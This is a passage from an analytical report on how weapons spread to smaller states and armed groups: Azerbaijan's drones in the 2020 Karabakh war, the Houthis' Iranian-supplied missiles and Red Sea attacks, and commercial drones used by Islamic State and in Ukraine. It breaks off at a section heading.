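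Many observers concluded that Azerbaijan had bought an air force cheaply. Uzi Rubin, a former head of Israel's missile-defence organisation, gives perhaps the boldest version in *The Second Nagorno-Karabakh War* (2020). He argues that unmanned aircraft destroyed Armenia's air defences and then its ground forces, forcing it to accept a humiliating ceasefire. Oryx's *A Monument of Victory* (2021) claims that without the TB2 drone, the region would probably still be in Armenian hands. *Are New and Emerging Technologies Game-Changers for Smaller Powers?* (2021), by Claesson and Carlander, one of them a Swedish general, presents the war as a lesson for small countries facing larger enemies.

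The timing of Azerbaijan's victory supports those who credit it to drones. Azerbaijan had been richer than Armenia for years and had Israeli loitering munitions by 2016, yet it had made only small gains. After the July 2020 clashes, an Armenian general boasted that his troops had destroyed more than a dozen Israeli strike drones within days. Hecht says the only change Azerbaijan then made was to add the TB2, which could fire from up to eight kilometres away, beyond the effective reach of most of Armenia's short-range defences. Azerbaijan had won the war about four months after the clashes. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because Azerbaijan also launched a full-scale offensive this time and had much more help from Turkey. Hecht acknowledges that it may also have held back most of its loitering munitions in July.

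Hecht's conclusion is more measured than Rubin's, and I think it holds up against most of the objections to Rubin's. He sees a strategic revolution, because states that cannot afford a good conventional air force can now use drones to do part of its work. He does not see a tactical one, because such an air force would have done at least as well against Armenia. Azerbaijan flew about 600 sorties with crewed aircraft, mostly Su-25 attack jets and helicopters, but it had nothing like the American or Israeli air forces.

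Kofman (2020), an American specialist on post-Soviet militaries, called the war "an evolution more so than a revolution" in air power. But he wrote in Russia Matters that drones were giving small and middle powers the benefits of aviation very cheaply and were spreading faster than the defences against them, though he expected the defences to catch up eventually.

### The case that Armenia's defences were the cause

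Calcara and colleagues argue that the outcome depended on how well each side hid its own forces and found the enemy's. Drones, like any other aircraft, try to reach their targets without exposing themselves to fire, while defenders try to detect them and stay concealed. Both sides keep adapting, and the side that does worse suffers heavily.

Defenders in Libya and Syria had shot down some of the same types of drone that succeeded in Karabakh, so the aircraft alone cannot explain the result. Most of Armenia's missile systems were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s. Some could not detect small, slow aircraft, and others could not reach a TB2 drone at its usual height. The systems also shared little data, so a crew that saw a drone often could not pass the target to a crew able to hit it. Armenian commanders placed their air defences too far forward and moved troops in the open in daylight.

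The terrain added to these problems. Mountains block radar, and no part of the enclave was more than 70 kilometres from Azerbaijan's border, so Azerbaijan could easily support its drones and troops from nearby bases. Better defences arrived late in the war and in small numbers. A Russian jamming system disrupted Azerbaijani drone operations, though only for four days according to CSIS, and newer missiles shot down a few drones.

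Hecht accepts most of this but thinks better hiding would have helped less than Calcara and colleagues suggest. Much of the theatre has no tall vegetation, and some of the videos show drones finding equipment under camouflage nets or in small woods. An army that hides also has trouble bringing up reinforcements. He thinks the only real remedy is a mobile defence that can shoot down drones and their munitions. If he is right, training and discipline can do little to protect a state without modern air defences, so cheap drones are a more serious threat than Calcara and colleagues suggest.

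Calcara and colleagues also reject the idea that drones helped the weak, because Azerbaijan was the stronger side. Claesson and Carlander describe the two forces as about evenly matched in numbers, and Hecht calls them peers. The spending figures support Calcara and colleagues, though the similar death tolls suggest that Azerbaijan's advantage on the ground was much smaller than its advantage in money. Drones widened the gap between Azerbaijan and Armenia, but they were still levelling in the sense that they let a country with a tiny fraction of America's defence budget do something that had previously required a large modern air force.

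The air-power argument explains why Azerbaijan, which had been richer for years, succeeded only in 2020, but not why similar drones did worse elsewhere or why so many Azerbaijani soldiers died. Calcara and colleagues explain both, but say less about why Armenia's old defences had been good enough until that autumn. They acknowledge that their evidence is not definitive and covers only the drones of the time. The two accounts are compatible if the TB2 let Azerbaijan exploit a weakness that Armenia had left unaddressed for years.

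### Armenia had missiles and drones too

Armenia shows how little a country can gain from merely owning advanced weapons. It had old Soviet Scud and Tochka ballistic missiles, and in 2016 it became one of the few countries to own Russia's accurate Iskander. It had Russian Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones, several small drones of its own design and a domestically made loitering munition. Russia delivered four modern Su-30SM fighters in 2019, but they do not appear to have flown in the war.

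Armenia's Iskanders had very little effect. Footage of a launch appeared only on 9 November, the day before the truce, and unconfirmed reports say that an Israeli-made interceptor shot one down. CSIS suggests that both countries were saving small stocks of missiles in case the war went on, and perhaps also wanted to avoid escalation. Armenia fired its older missiles at Ganja, Azerbaijan's second city, where ballistic missile attacks killed about 30 people without changing the course of the war. Azerbaijan fired a LORA, its own expensive missile, at a bridge that carried Armenian supplies, but failed to put the bridge out of use.

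Armenia lacked a way to find moving targets and hit them day after day. Its main strength was hundreds of unguided guns and rocket launchers, and its command systems were inadequate, according to *RETEX*, a French study of the war. Its Orlan-10 drones appeared only after Azerbaijan controlled the air. Armenia had also started buying arms late. 1lurer.am (2021), an Armenian news site, reports from SIPRI data that 62 per cent of the country's arms imports for the decade arrived in 2019.

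The 2016 fighting gave Armenian leaders some warning. Afterwards the president dismissed the heads of military intelligence, communications and arms procurement, according to an article on the website of the University of Southern California's Dornsife college. Four years later the army still had only six Tor systems. A parliamentary inquiry's report on the defeat may explain why, but the authorities refused to declassify it, according to JAMnews' *Armenian society kept in dark over Karabakh war defeat*. *Families seek answers on 44-day war findings* (2026) reports that relatives of missing soldiers were still demanding its publication in March 2026.

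Armenia also suffered from weak support by its patron, Russia, which had sold arms to both sides and did little to help Armenia during the war, whereas Turkey committed itself to Azerbaijan. Because the two countries differed in money, air defences and outside help as well as in drones, comparing them cannot isolate what the TB2 contributed. The comparison does show that owning precise missiles and some drones is not enough to win.

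### From the 2023 offensive to Armenia's rearmament

The truce did not hold. In September 2022 Azerbaijan attacked along the border with Armenia itself and again used TB2s extensively (Janovsky, Dan and colleagues, *War Once More*, 2022). Hundreds of soldiers from the two sides died.

A year later Azerbaijan took the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in about a day. The Armenian forces there accepted a ceasefire on 20 September 2023 and agreed to hand over all their weapons, according to *Documenting Equipment Losses During The September 2023 Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* (Janovsky, Dan and colleagues, 2023). More than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the whole population, then fled. This second victory is poor evidence about drones, because Azerbaijan had blockaded the region for months, Russia's peacekeepers did not stop the attack, and Armenia's army stayed out of it. In May, Armenia's prime minister had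 also offered to recognise the region as Azerbaijan's in return for guarantees for its Armenian population, according to *Prime Minister testifies before parliamentary war commission* (International IDEA, 2023).

During the 2020 war, Canada suspended exports of the TB2's camera system to Turkey. *Technological Asymmetry as a Force Multiplier* (de Carvalho and Schneider, 2026) says this pushed the Turkish company Aselsan to develop a substitute. The paper uses the case to argue that a country gains lasting independence only when it can produce and modify its weapons. Azerbaijan won its war without that ability, but it might have struggled to keep up a longer one if Turkey had withdrawn its help.

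Russia is no longer Armenia's main source of new weapons. ARKA's *New stage in Armenia-India defense partnership* cites Indian media estimates from August 2026 that Armenia's contracts with India are worth nearly $2 billion, about three times its defence budget for 2020. The partnership now includes training and talks on joint production. *Armenia to purchase six Airbus helicopters* reports that in June 2026 Armenia also signed its first contract with Airbus Helicopters, for six H145 transport aircraft.

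Armenia's purchases include Indian Akash air-defence missiles and French radars, which address the weakness in air defence that Azerbaijan exploited in 2020. It is still unknown whether Armenian crews can link them into a working network, because they have not yet used them in a war.

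## The Houthis: how an armed group came to fire anti-ship missiles

The Houthis, the armed group that rules Yemen's capital and most of its north-west, cannot sign contracts for missiles and drones as Armenia and Azerbaijan could, because they are not a state. The UN Security Council has banned arms transfers to them since April 2015, and the territory they hold is among the poorest in the world. Even so, they have sunk four merchant ships, hit Israel's main airport with a ballistic missile and become the first force to fire ballistic missiles at ships in combat. Whether other armed groups could do the same depends largely on how much of this capability is the Houthis' own and how much comes from Iran, their patron.

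### What the Houthis captured in 2014 and 2015

The Houthis, who call themselves Ansar Allah, grew out of a religious revival among the Zaydis, a branch of Shia Islam in Yemen's northern highlands. They fought six wars against President Ali Abdullah Saleh's government between 2004 and 2010. Saleh lost office in 2012 and then allied himself with the Houthis, who took the capital, Sana'a, with his help in September 2014. Saleh's successor fled to Saudi Arabia, which assembled a coalition of Arab states and began bombing the Houthis in March 2015.

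When the Houthis entered Sana'a, their most advanced weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles, according to The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, which draws on about 150 interviews and a database of seized cargoes. They then took over much of the national arsenal, which included Scud ballistic missiles (around 300, the coalition estimated) and the Tochka, a more accurate Soviet missile with a shorter range.

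The Houthis acquired people as well as weapons. They absorbed much of Yemen's intelligence and security apparatus, including many of its officers (Michael Horton, CTC Sentinel, 2026). They probably also gained some trained missile crews, because part of the army was loyal to Saleh. A militia would normally need years to build an organisation that could operate ballistic missiles, but the Houthis took over much of an existing one.

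Within days of its first strikes, the coalition announced that it had destroyed most of the missiles. *The Missile War in Yemen* (Williams and Shaikh 2020) shows that this claim was premature. On 6 June 2015 the Houthis and their allies fired a Scud towards a Saudi air base. That September a single Tochka killed 60 coalition soldiers at a base in Marib, and in December another killed more than 100 in Taiz. Both Tochka strikes remain among the deadliest of the war, and neither required any new weapon from Iran. The Century Foundation estimates that the captured long-range missiles ran out by mid-2017.

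### First uses and how late they came

In 2016 the Houthis began using missiles that had never been in Yemen's arsenal. That September they fired the Burkan-1, a modified Scud, at a Saudi air base in Taif. In November 2017 its successor, the Burkan-2H, flew more than 800 kilometres and nearly hit Riyadh's airport.

The war at sea began on 1 October 2016, when an anti-ship cruise missile badly damaged the *Swift*, a transport ship operated by the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Over the next two weeks the Houthis fired at American destroyers on three occasions without hitting one. After the second attack, the US Navy destroyed coastal radar stations that had helped the Houthis aim. Without permanent radar, the Houthis came to rely on small boats to report roughly where ships were, so their targeting network was poor even though they had the missiles.

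| Weapon | First known Houthi use | Great-power original | Years behind | Precedent from Iran or its allies | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scud ballistic missile | June 2015 | German V-2, 1944 | 71 | Iran fired Scuds at Iraq, 1985 | 30 |
| Burkan-2H, a longer-range ballistic missile | 2017 | German V-2, 1944 | 73 | Iran tested the similar Qiam, 2010 | 7 |
| Anti-ship cruise missile | October 2016 | Soviet Styx, fired by Egypt, 1967 | 49 | Hezbollah hit the *Hanit*, 2006 | 10 |
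| One-way attack drone | 2016 | American Switchblade, about 2012 | 4 | Hezbollah launched Iranian Ababils, 2006 | 10 |
| Land-attack cruise missile | 2019 | American Tomahawk, 1991 | 28 | Iran's strike on Saudi oil plants, 2019 | 0 |
| Anti-ship ballistic missile | Late 2023 | Chinese DF-21D, deployed about 2010 | 13 | Iran unveiled the Khalij Fars, 2011 | 12 |

The Iranian dates mix combat uses with tests and unveilings, so they are only a rough guide. The lag also depends on which weapon counts as the original. If the count for anti-ship weapons starts with the guided bombs that sank the *Roma* in 1943, the Houthis were 73 years behind instead of 49.

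The anti-ship ballistic missile has no use lag, since no great power had fired one at a ship in war before the Houthis did. The Houthis paraded their version, the Asif, in 2022. Iran Watch's *Iran Solidifies Missile Support to the Houthis* matches its external features to the Khalij Fars, an Iranian missile with a seeker that homes on an image of the target. A patron state that has a new weapon but few chances to try it has some reason to let a client use it first.

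Much of the drop in the table, from a lag of 71 years to almost none, comes from the young-technology bias, because a missile that China deployed in about 2010 can't yet have a 70-year lag. The lags behind Iran are better evidence, and they suggest that by 2019 the Houthis were getting some designs about as soon as Iran was ready to use them.

Some of the strikes the Houthis claimed are doubtful. Saudi Arabia came under attack from 2015 onwards, and a drone caused minor damage to an oil facility outside Riyadh in July 2018. The same month, Houthi media said a drone had hit Abu Dhabi's airport, which the UAE denied. Ten months later the Houthis released a video of a drone crashing into a catering truck, but passengers would very likely have noticed such a crash when it happened. The first attack the UAE acknowledged killed three people in Abu Dhabi in January 2022. The Houthis also claimed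 the September 2019 strike on the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais, which Williams and Shaikh attribute to Iran.

### Where the weapons come from

*How Seized Stockpiles, Iran and Chinese Parts Built the Houthis' Missile* (Abdelrahman, 2026) attributes the missile to three sources. The captured stockpile is well documented, but the roles of Iran and Chinese parts are disputed.

In 2017 UN investigators examined the wreckage of missiles in Saudi Arabia and traced one type, the Burkan-2H, to Iran. Smugglers had apparently brought it into Yemen in pieces. The American ambassador to the UN called the evidence that Iran was supplying missiles directly "undeniable", but Shephard Media's *UN report says Iran violated Yemen arms embargo* explains that the investigators could not identify the supplier and faulted Iran for failing to prevent the transfer. Iran called the evidence about the missile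 fired at Riyadh's airport fabricated. At that stage, the evidence established the missile's origin and strongly suggested that Iran had transferred it deliberately.

The evidence that Iran deliberately armed the Houthis has since become much stronger. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Seized at Sea* (2024) states that the Quds Force, the foreign arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, has smuggled weapons and parts to the Houthis since 2015. The United States is a party to the conflict, but captured cargoes support its assessment. In June 2025 the National Resistance Forces, a Yemeni faction that opposes the Houthis, stopped a dhow carrying 750 tons of munitions and equipment from Djibouti. U.S. Central Command's *Yemeni Partners Successfully Interdict Massive Iranian Weapons Shipment Bound for the Houthis* relays the faction's report that the cargo included manuals in Farsi and that a company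 linked to Iran's defence ministry had made many of the systems. The systems included at least six Ghadir anti-ship cruise missiles. MAX Security's *NRF seizes extensive Iranian arms shipment to Houthis in Red Sea* traces this missile family mainly to China's C-802.

The best independent check on that cargo comes from Conflict Armament Research (CAR), whose investigators inspect captured weapons in person. *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* documents more than 800 missile and drone components from seizures in the Red Sea. The Jerusalem Post quotes CAR's finding that the parts carried codes showing which missile each belonged to, and that the codes used Iranian names. For instance, a part for the missile the Houthis call the Saqr carried the missile's Iranian designation, 358. CAR's head of research called the shipments "DIY kits" (quoted in AlTaher, 2026, *Houthis expand arsenal with drones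 and missiles from Iran*). The labels are good evidence that somebody in Iran's supply network packed the parts for assembly in Yemen, which implies that the Houthis have people who can assemble them.

**Commercial parts.** CAR could link only 5 per cent of the components to Iranian production. The rest carried the brands of companies from countries such as China, Germany, Japan and the United States, but some were counterfeit, and a brand name doesn't show who bought a part or sent it to Yemen. Iran probably builds missiles from foreign electronics, so its share of the weapons supplied could be larger than 5 per cent. Some of the components were less than two years old, so the purchasing networks were still working despite the sanctions.

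The Houthis also buy some of their equipment themselves. In the Century Foundation's database of almost 140 seizures, 37.5 per cent of the items seized between 2015 and 2018 came from Iran. Between 2021 and 2025, China was the largest source, with 35 per cent, and Iran's share fell to 21 per cent. Parts and raw materials made up over 80 per cent of what patrols and customs officers seized in 2024 and 2025. Between July and October 2025, officials at the port of Aden intercepted dozens of shipments that included drone components and precision machine tools.

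Seizure records are seriously limited because they cover only intercepted shipments. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but their opponents have captured only five motors for these missiles during the war, all in one shipment. The crew of the dhow stopped in June 2025 reportedly said it had made the same trip twelve times in eighteen months. If missile parts travel by better-hidden routes than drone parts, the database will understate how much the Houthis depend on Iran.

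Hezbollah advisers began working with the Houthis around 2006. According to confidential sources cited in the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025), Hezbollah specialists are still in Yemen advising on missile and drone operations. The UN panel, which monitors the embargo, had no arms expert at the time and no access to Houthi territory, so this claim is less certain than its findings on cargoes.

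**Local assembly.** According to TRENDS MENA, an earlier Panel report found that the Houthis assembled most of their drones, explosive boats and short-range rockets themselves, using engines and electronics from abroad. The Century Foundation concludes that they make the bodies, fuel and explosives for larger missiles but depend on Iran for designs, guidance systems and motors. Satellite data show that night-time light at six suspected factories or depots increased from 2020, most sharply between 2023 and 2025. The increase is consistent with growing production, but light is evidence only of activity at the sites.

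### What the missiles achieved

For the first eight years, the advanced weapons brought limited military results. Out of hundreds of ballistic missile launches, Williams and Shaikh count only seven strikes that caused significant coalition losses. Coalition forces reported more than 162 interceptions by April 2020, though UN investigators or journalists disputed some of them. Attacks on tankers in 2018 stopped Saudi oil shipments for just ten days through the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. Small anti-tank and shoulder-fired missiles were the most useful weapons for holding territory, and they contributed to the UAE's decision to withdraw most of its troops in 2019.

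The Red Sea campaign had a far larger effect. In November 2023, after Israel's offensive in Gaza began, the Houthis seized a car carrier, the *Galaxy Leader*, and started attacking merchant ships they associated with Israel. The Century Foundation counts more than 115 complex attacks on merchant ships and warships in the two years to October 2025. The Houthis' leader claimed 1,679 attacks by July 2025, which includes attacks on Israel and evidently counts individual weapons. Even careful tallies are uncertain: the UN Panel reports at least 25 attacks on merchant vessels in the year to July 2025, but elsewhere says that only nine of the 25 were directed against such vessels.

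Four ships sank, equal to about 3.5 per cent of the attacks in The Century Foundation's count. The risk to crews was enough to make many shipping companies divert around Africa, though a navy trying to destroy an enemy fleet would consider that sinking rate a failure. According to the Panel, traffic through the Suez Canal fell by 70 per cent, and the route around Africa took about two weeks longer. The average cost of sending a container rose from $1,660 in 2023 to nearly $6,000 in 2024, though not all of that was due to the attacks. The Panel puts Egypt's loss of canal revenue at $800 million a month, but its other figures, a fall of just over 70 per cent from $10 billion a year, imply closer to $600 million.

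The Houthis took seven years to get from their first anti-ship missile to this result. In that time they gained more missiles and drones, but they also chose easier targets. Merchant ships have no defences, follow predictable routes and normally broadcast their positions for safety. The Houthis never sank an American warship, despite repeated attempts.

Israel was better protected. Its government told the Panel that the Houthis fired 101 ballistic missiles at it between September 2024 and 7 July 2025. Israel intercepted 57 of them, four hit, 38 failed on their own and two are unaccounted for. Israel therefore intercepted 93 per cent of the 61 missiles that either hit or were intercepted. More than a third of all the missiles failed, which is a high rate for a weapon that Iran supplies or designs. Assembly in Yemen and the long flight may both have contributed. One of the four hits, at Ben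 Gurion airport on 4 May 2025, halted air traffic.

Defence was expensive even when it worked. The Century Foundation reports that the Houthis shot down as many as 25 American Reaper drones, together worth more than $750 million. The US Navy also lost two F-18 fighters from an aircraft carrier during the 2025 campaign, at least one as the ship turned to avoid an attack. These losses don't include the interceptor missiles, many of which cost over $1 million each, or the cost of keeping warships in the area for months.

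### The American campaign and the later sinkings

The United States and Britain had been bombing Houthi launch sites since January 2024. In March 2025 the United States began a much heavier campaign, Operation Rough Rider. The Panel gives the number of strikes as more than 800 in one passage and more than 1,000 in another, while the Houthis said there were 1,712. One strike, on a migrant detention centre in Saada, killed at least 68 detainees.

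American officials estimated that ballistic missile launches fell sharply, but military experts from several countries told the Panel that the effect on Houthi capabilities was limited. Losing depots hurt the Houthis most. They also lost some skilled assemblers and drone operators, but enough people who knew how to make the weapons survived.

Oman brokered a truce on 6 May. The Houthis agreed to stop attacking American and British ships but reserved the right to attack Israel and ships connected with it. Some American officials regarded this as a capitulation. Two months later, the Houthis sank two Greek-managed cargo ships, the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*, within days of each other, killing several sailors. The sinkings showed that the Houthis could still close in on a merchant ship and sink it. Because the truce covered neither ship, they are not evidence that the United States had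 failed to deter attacks on the ships it did cover. The Panel describes attacks that combined small boats, drones and missiles, so the sinkings cannot be attributed to Iran's most advanced weapons alone.

The Houthis suspended their campaign in November 2025, after a ceasefire in Gaza. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the Houthis threatened to resume it but held back. The National's *More weapons less action* (2026) dates their entry into the war to late March and early April, and describes them as largely restrained after an April truce. Horton suggested in March that they were weighing how much more fighting their supporters in Yemen would tolerate as Iranian aid shrank.

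The Houthis' restraint ended on 20 July, when they declared an embargo on Saudi shipping in the Red Sea. On 11 August an attack killed four crew members of the *Tihamah*, a small cargo ship. Yemen's government blamed the Houthis, but MarineLink's *Four Killed in Houthi-Backed Red Sea Attack* (2026) notes that they had not claimed it. In November the Saudi-led coalition said it had struck the port of Hodeidah, and the Houthis told ships to leave Saudi Arabia's Red Sea ports, according to gCaptain's *Houthis Order Ships to Leave Saudi Red Sea Ports After Hodeidah Airstrikes* (2026). By the end of the month they had claimed a strike on Jeddah, but The DeepDraft's *Houthis Order Ships Out of Saudi Red Sea Ports* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia had not confirmed any damage.

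### Iran's arsenal or the Houthis' own

One side of the dispute holds that the Houthis are firing Iranian weapons. Williams and Shaikh wrote in 2020 that Iranian support let the Houthis field a diverse range of missiles despite lacking significant industry. An arms expert commissioned by The Century Foundation found an Iranian counterpart for every major Houthi missile and aerial drone. CAR's labels also support this view, since a group that designed its own missiles would have little reason to put Iranian names on the parts.

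The other side holds that the Houthis now produce weapons themselves. They make landmines in enormous numbers, run their own purchasing networks and have kept going after losing factories and depots. The UN Panel reports that they have also trained members of Al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group, in drone technology and explosives. Although experts think the Samad drones that have reached Israel are an Iranian design, the Houthis had them before anyone identified them in Iran's arsenal.

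How much the Houthis depend on Iran varies with the weapon. Fabian Hinz, a missile analyst whose work Yemen Today republished, argues that the Houthis cannot make the guidance, control and propulsion parts even for simple drones, but can buy many of them commercially without Iran's help. More advanced drones contain a larger share of Iranian parts. The Houthis largely make their own mines and short-range rockets. They could probably keep fielding simple drones without Iran, but probably could not keep fielding anti-ship and long-range ballistic missiles for long. Iranian supply explains the missiles well, but commercial access to parts is a stronger explanation for the drones.

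A comparison within Yemen strengthens the case for Iran's importance. Al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch can use many of the same smugglers and shops as the Houthis, but it has no ballistic or anti-ship missiles. The Panel records 39 attacks by Al-Qaeda's branch in the first seven months of 2025, with roadside bombs, snipers and armed drones. Its lack of a patron cannot fully explain the missing missiles, because it also has no capital city to tax and no captured army. Still, commercial markets alone supplied it with drones but no missile comparable to the Asif.

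An armed group that could not have built its missiles can still make its own political decisions, including when to fire them. The Houthis made a de-escalation deal with Saudi Arabia in 2019, years before Iran improved its relations with the kingdom, and they stayed out of the first month of Iran's war in 2026.

### What a break in supply would show

Only a long interruption of Iranian supply could show how much the Houthis can do alone. The interruption would have to outlast their stockpile, whose size outsiders do not know, and inspectors would have to confirm that no Iranian parts were arriving by dhow, by land or through container ports.

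If launches of anti-ship and ballistic missiles then dwindled while drone attacks continued, the Houthis essentially depended on Iran for the missiles. If launches went on for years, and the wreckage contained newly made parts without Iranian labels, the Houthis would have learned to build them. A rising failure rate would suggest that they were replacing some Iranian parts with local ones that worked less well. Fewer launches alone would prove little, because the Houthis have stopped firing several times for political reasons.

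The war of 2026 has disrupted Iranian supply, but it isn't a clean test of how the Houthis would manage without it. The Stimson Center describes heavy bombing in March of Bandar Abbas, the Iranian port where much of the smuggling started. A vessel that left during the bombing carried copper wire and medicines but no known missile parts. The Joint Maritime Information Center's *Update 112 to JMIC Advisory Note* (2026) records that American forces were still enforcing a naval blockade in the Gulf of Oman in November. But nobody has verified that the other smuggling routes closed. The Jerusalem Post's *Houthis improving their missiles during current ceasefire, sources tell 'Post'* cites unnamed sources who said in June that the group was increasing its missiles' range and accuracy.

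Even after a complete break with Iran, the Houthis would still have their Chinese and other commercial suppliers. In November 2025, the Security Council asked its experts to report on components and chemicals that have both civilian and military uses (United Nations, 2025). China and Russia abstained on the resolution. Cutting off these goods would require policing ordinary trade with a country that imports most of what it needs, rather than stopping a single patron.

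## Commercial and low-cost drones: from shop shelf to battlefield

A commercial drone is an uncrewed aircraft, or a set of parts for one, that companies sell to civilians and that fighters adapt for war. The typical example is the quadcopter, a small four-rotor aircraft with a camera, flown by hobbyists and film-makers. Some groups armed their quadcopters seven years after others that had access to the same shops, so commercial availability alone does not explain the timing.

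### Islamic State's drones in Iraq and Syria

*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, traces the first large programme of this kind. Islamic State seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014 and at first used small drones mainly for filming and scouting. It was already planning attacks in 2015. Iraqi forces later found forms from that year on which drone operators ticked the type of mission they had flown, with "bombing" and "explosive plane" among the options.

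In October 2016 a drone with a bomb hidden inside killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. In January 2017 Islamic State released a video of quadcopters dropping small munitions on its enemies, and by the spring it was carrying out 60 to more than 100 such attacks a month. General Raymond Thomas, who led US Special Operations Command, recalled a 24-hour period in early 2017 when 70 drones were in the air and the Iraqi advance almost stopped. American jets controlled the sky above, but troops on the ground could only shoot at the drones with small arms.

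Military officials believed the drones had killed only a little more than a dozen people, although a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital was receiving at least ten patients a day injured in drone attacks. The drones' main military value was to slow down soldiers who had assumed the sky was safe.

Islamic State bought its equipment from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers handled some of the purchases through technology businesses in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. On one day in March 2015, one of them placed the same $1,376 order for drone parts 12 times with one company, all for delivery to a Turkish town an hour's drive from territory the group held. The purchases appear to have been legal. Turkish authorities detained one shipment and returned it to the seller, and another company cancelled an order. But Rassler concludes that the group could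 easily obtain drone parts from Western retailers.

Conflict Armament Research traced nine captured drones to seven sellers, none of which had supplied the brothers. Someone bought one of the nine through an Indian website in August 2016, and its owner activated it that November, apparently in Britain. Investigators found that it reached the Iraqi town of Tal Afar soon afterwards, within a few months of the sale.

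The Islamic State's drone programme shrank almost as fast as it had grown. By September 2017 observers reported only seven sightings of its drones in a month. American aircraft had spent the summer destroying depots, workshops and pilot schools, and had killed eight commanders who reportedly ran the supply. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, had programmed its products not to fly over large parts of Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon had also started a $700 million programme to develop defences such as jammers, lasers and nets.

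Rassler's evidence is not enough to separate the effects of these measures, but the loss of territory was probably the most important cause of the decline. Islamic State had built its programme using captured factories and central quality control, and it lost Mosul in July 2017. Spanish police did not arrest the surviving brother until that September, too late to explain the decline. Islamic State was spending thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment, far less than the Pentagon spent, although the Pentagon's money also paid for defences against other enemies.

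### Ukraine: from hobby drones to ten million a year

In 2022 Ukrainian soldiers and volunteers used hobby drones to find Russian targets and drop grenades on them. Many were Chinese-made Mavic quadcopters, which cost about $4,900 each according to allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026). During 2023 both armies turned to first-person-view (FPV) drones, one-way attack drones that a pilot steers into the target using live video from the drone's camera. They can cost as little as a few hundred dollars each.

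President Volodymyr Zelensky met with scepticism when he first promised that Ukraine would make a million drones a year. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports that by July 2026 he put output at 10 million a year, with a target of 20 million. Of this year's drones, 8 to 9 million are FPVs, according to *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026). The number of drones forced Russian commanders, who used to send assault groups of 30 to 50 soldiers, to change their tactics.

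*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that drone deliveries to the state procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. That is an increase of about 270 per cent, not the 370 per cent in the title, and it covers one agency's deliveries rather than the country's whole output.

In June 2026 Ukrainian officials attributed more than 90 per cent of Russia's losses to drones and said that drones had hit over 800,000 targets since January, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026). In September Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that drones accounted for over 95 per cent of strikes, according to Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026). Strikes and losses are different measures, because a strike can miss its target or hit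 a vehicle that is already wrecked.

Both figures come from a government that is promoting its drones, and they may have the same bias towards drones as the photographs from Nagorno-Karabakh. In early 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, gave a lower estimate, attributing 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small drones. Even that is a large share for a weapon that hardly existed in its current form three years earlier.

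If Ukraine made about 4 million FPVs in the first half of 2026 and used them all, the official figures imply about five drones for each of the 800,000 targets hit. At $400 per drone, each hit would cost about $2,000. An army can afford to miss four times out of five at that price, as advocates of precise mass argue, but only if its factories can replace the drones as fast as it uses them.

### Why buying a drone once is not enough

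An ordinary drone receives its pilot's commands and sends back video by radio. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, which drowns out the commands or the video. Drones from a shop are the easiest to jam because they use a few well-known frequencies. When their makers switch to other frequencies, the enemy builds jammers to cover those too, and the makers have to change the design again.

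Watling and Reynolds estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with jamming a major cause. In their 2025 study they found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets. From 2024 first Russia and then Ukraine fielded large numbers of drones controlled through a thin optical cable that trails behind them. Radio jamming does not affect these drones, but the cable adds weight and limits where they can fly. Both sides have also worked on software to guide a drone through the last part of its flight after it loses contact with the pilot.

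Larger drones go through a similar cycle. Ukraine learned to shoot down Russia's propeller-driven attack drones cheaply, partly with small interceptor drones, and Russia responded with faster jet-powered ones. By December 2026 Ukraine was shooting down 80 per cent of the jet-powered drones, according to its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, who still called the remaining 20 per cent "a bloody awful situation for us" (Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027, if the documents that Zelensky says Ukrainian intelligence obtained are genuine (Fratsyvir (2026), *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*).

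The ownership lag is therefore a poor guide to who can use cheap drones well. A drone that worked in spring may be useless by autumn, so an actor needs pilots who report what failed, engineers who can fix it and a supply of new parts. In terms of adoption capacity, cheap drones resemble suicide terrorism because both require little money but a good deal of organisational flexibility.

### Dependence on Chinese parts

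The Russian and Ukrainian armies both rely on China's drone industry. DJI, a Chinese drone maker, suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but resellers kept supplying both countries. Ukraine now assembles most of its own drones, but many of the motors, batteries, cameras and optical cables come from China. Russia's Garpiya, a long-range attack drone, reportedly has a Chinese engine.

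This gives the Chinese government influence over both armies. It began requiring export licences for certain drones and parts in September 2023. In May 2025 Zelensky accused it of blocking Mavic sales to Ukraine while allowing them to Russia. China denied this. American companies are also vulnerable to Chinese restrictions. Skydio, a leading drone maker, had to ration batteries after China imposed sanctions on it in October 2024.

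So far this influence has done little to keep drones from armed groups. According to Lawfare, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, has several DJI models. A licensing office can stop a large shipment to a known factory, but it is much less likely to catch someone who buys a few quadcopters and carries them across a desert. The supplier view therefore applies better to states that need millions of motors than to groups that need a hundred aircraft.

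### When other groups followed

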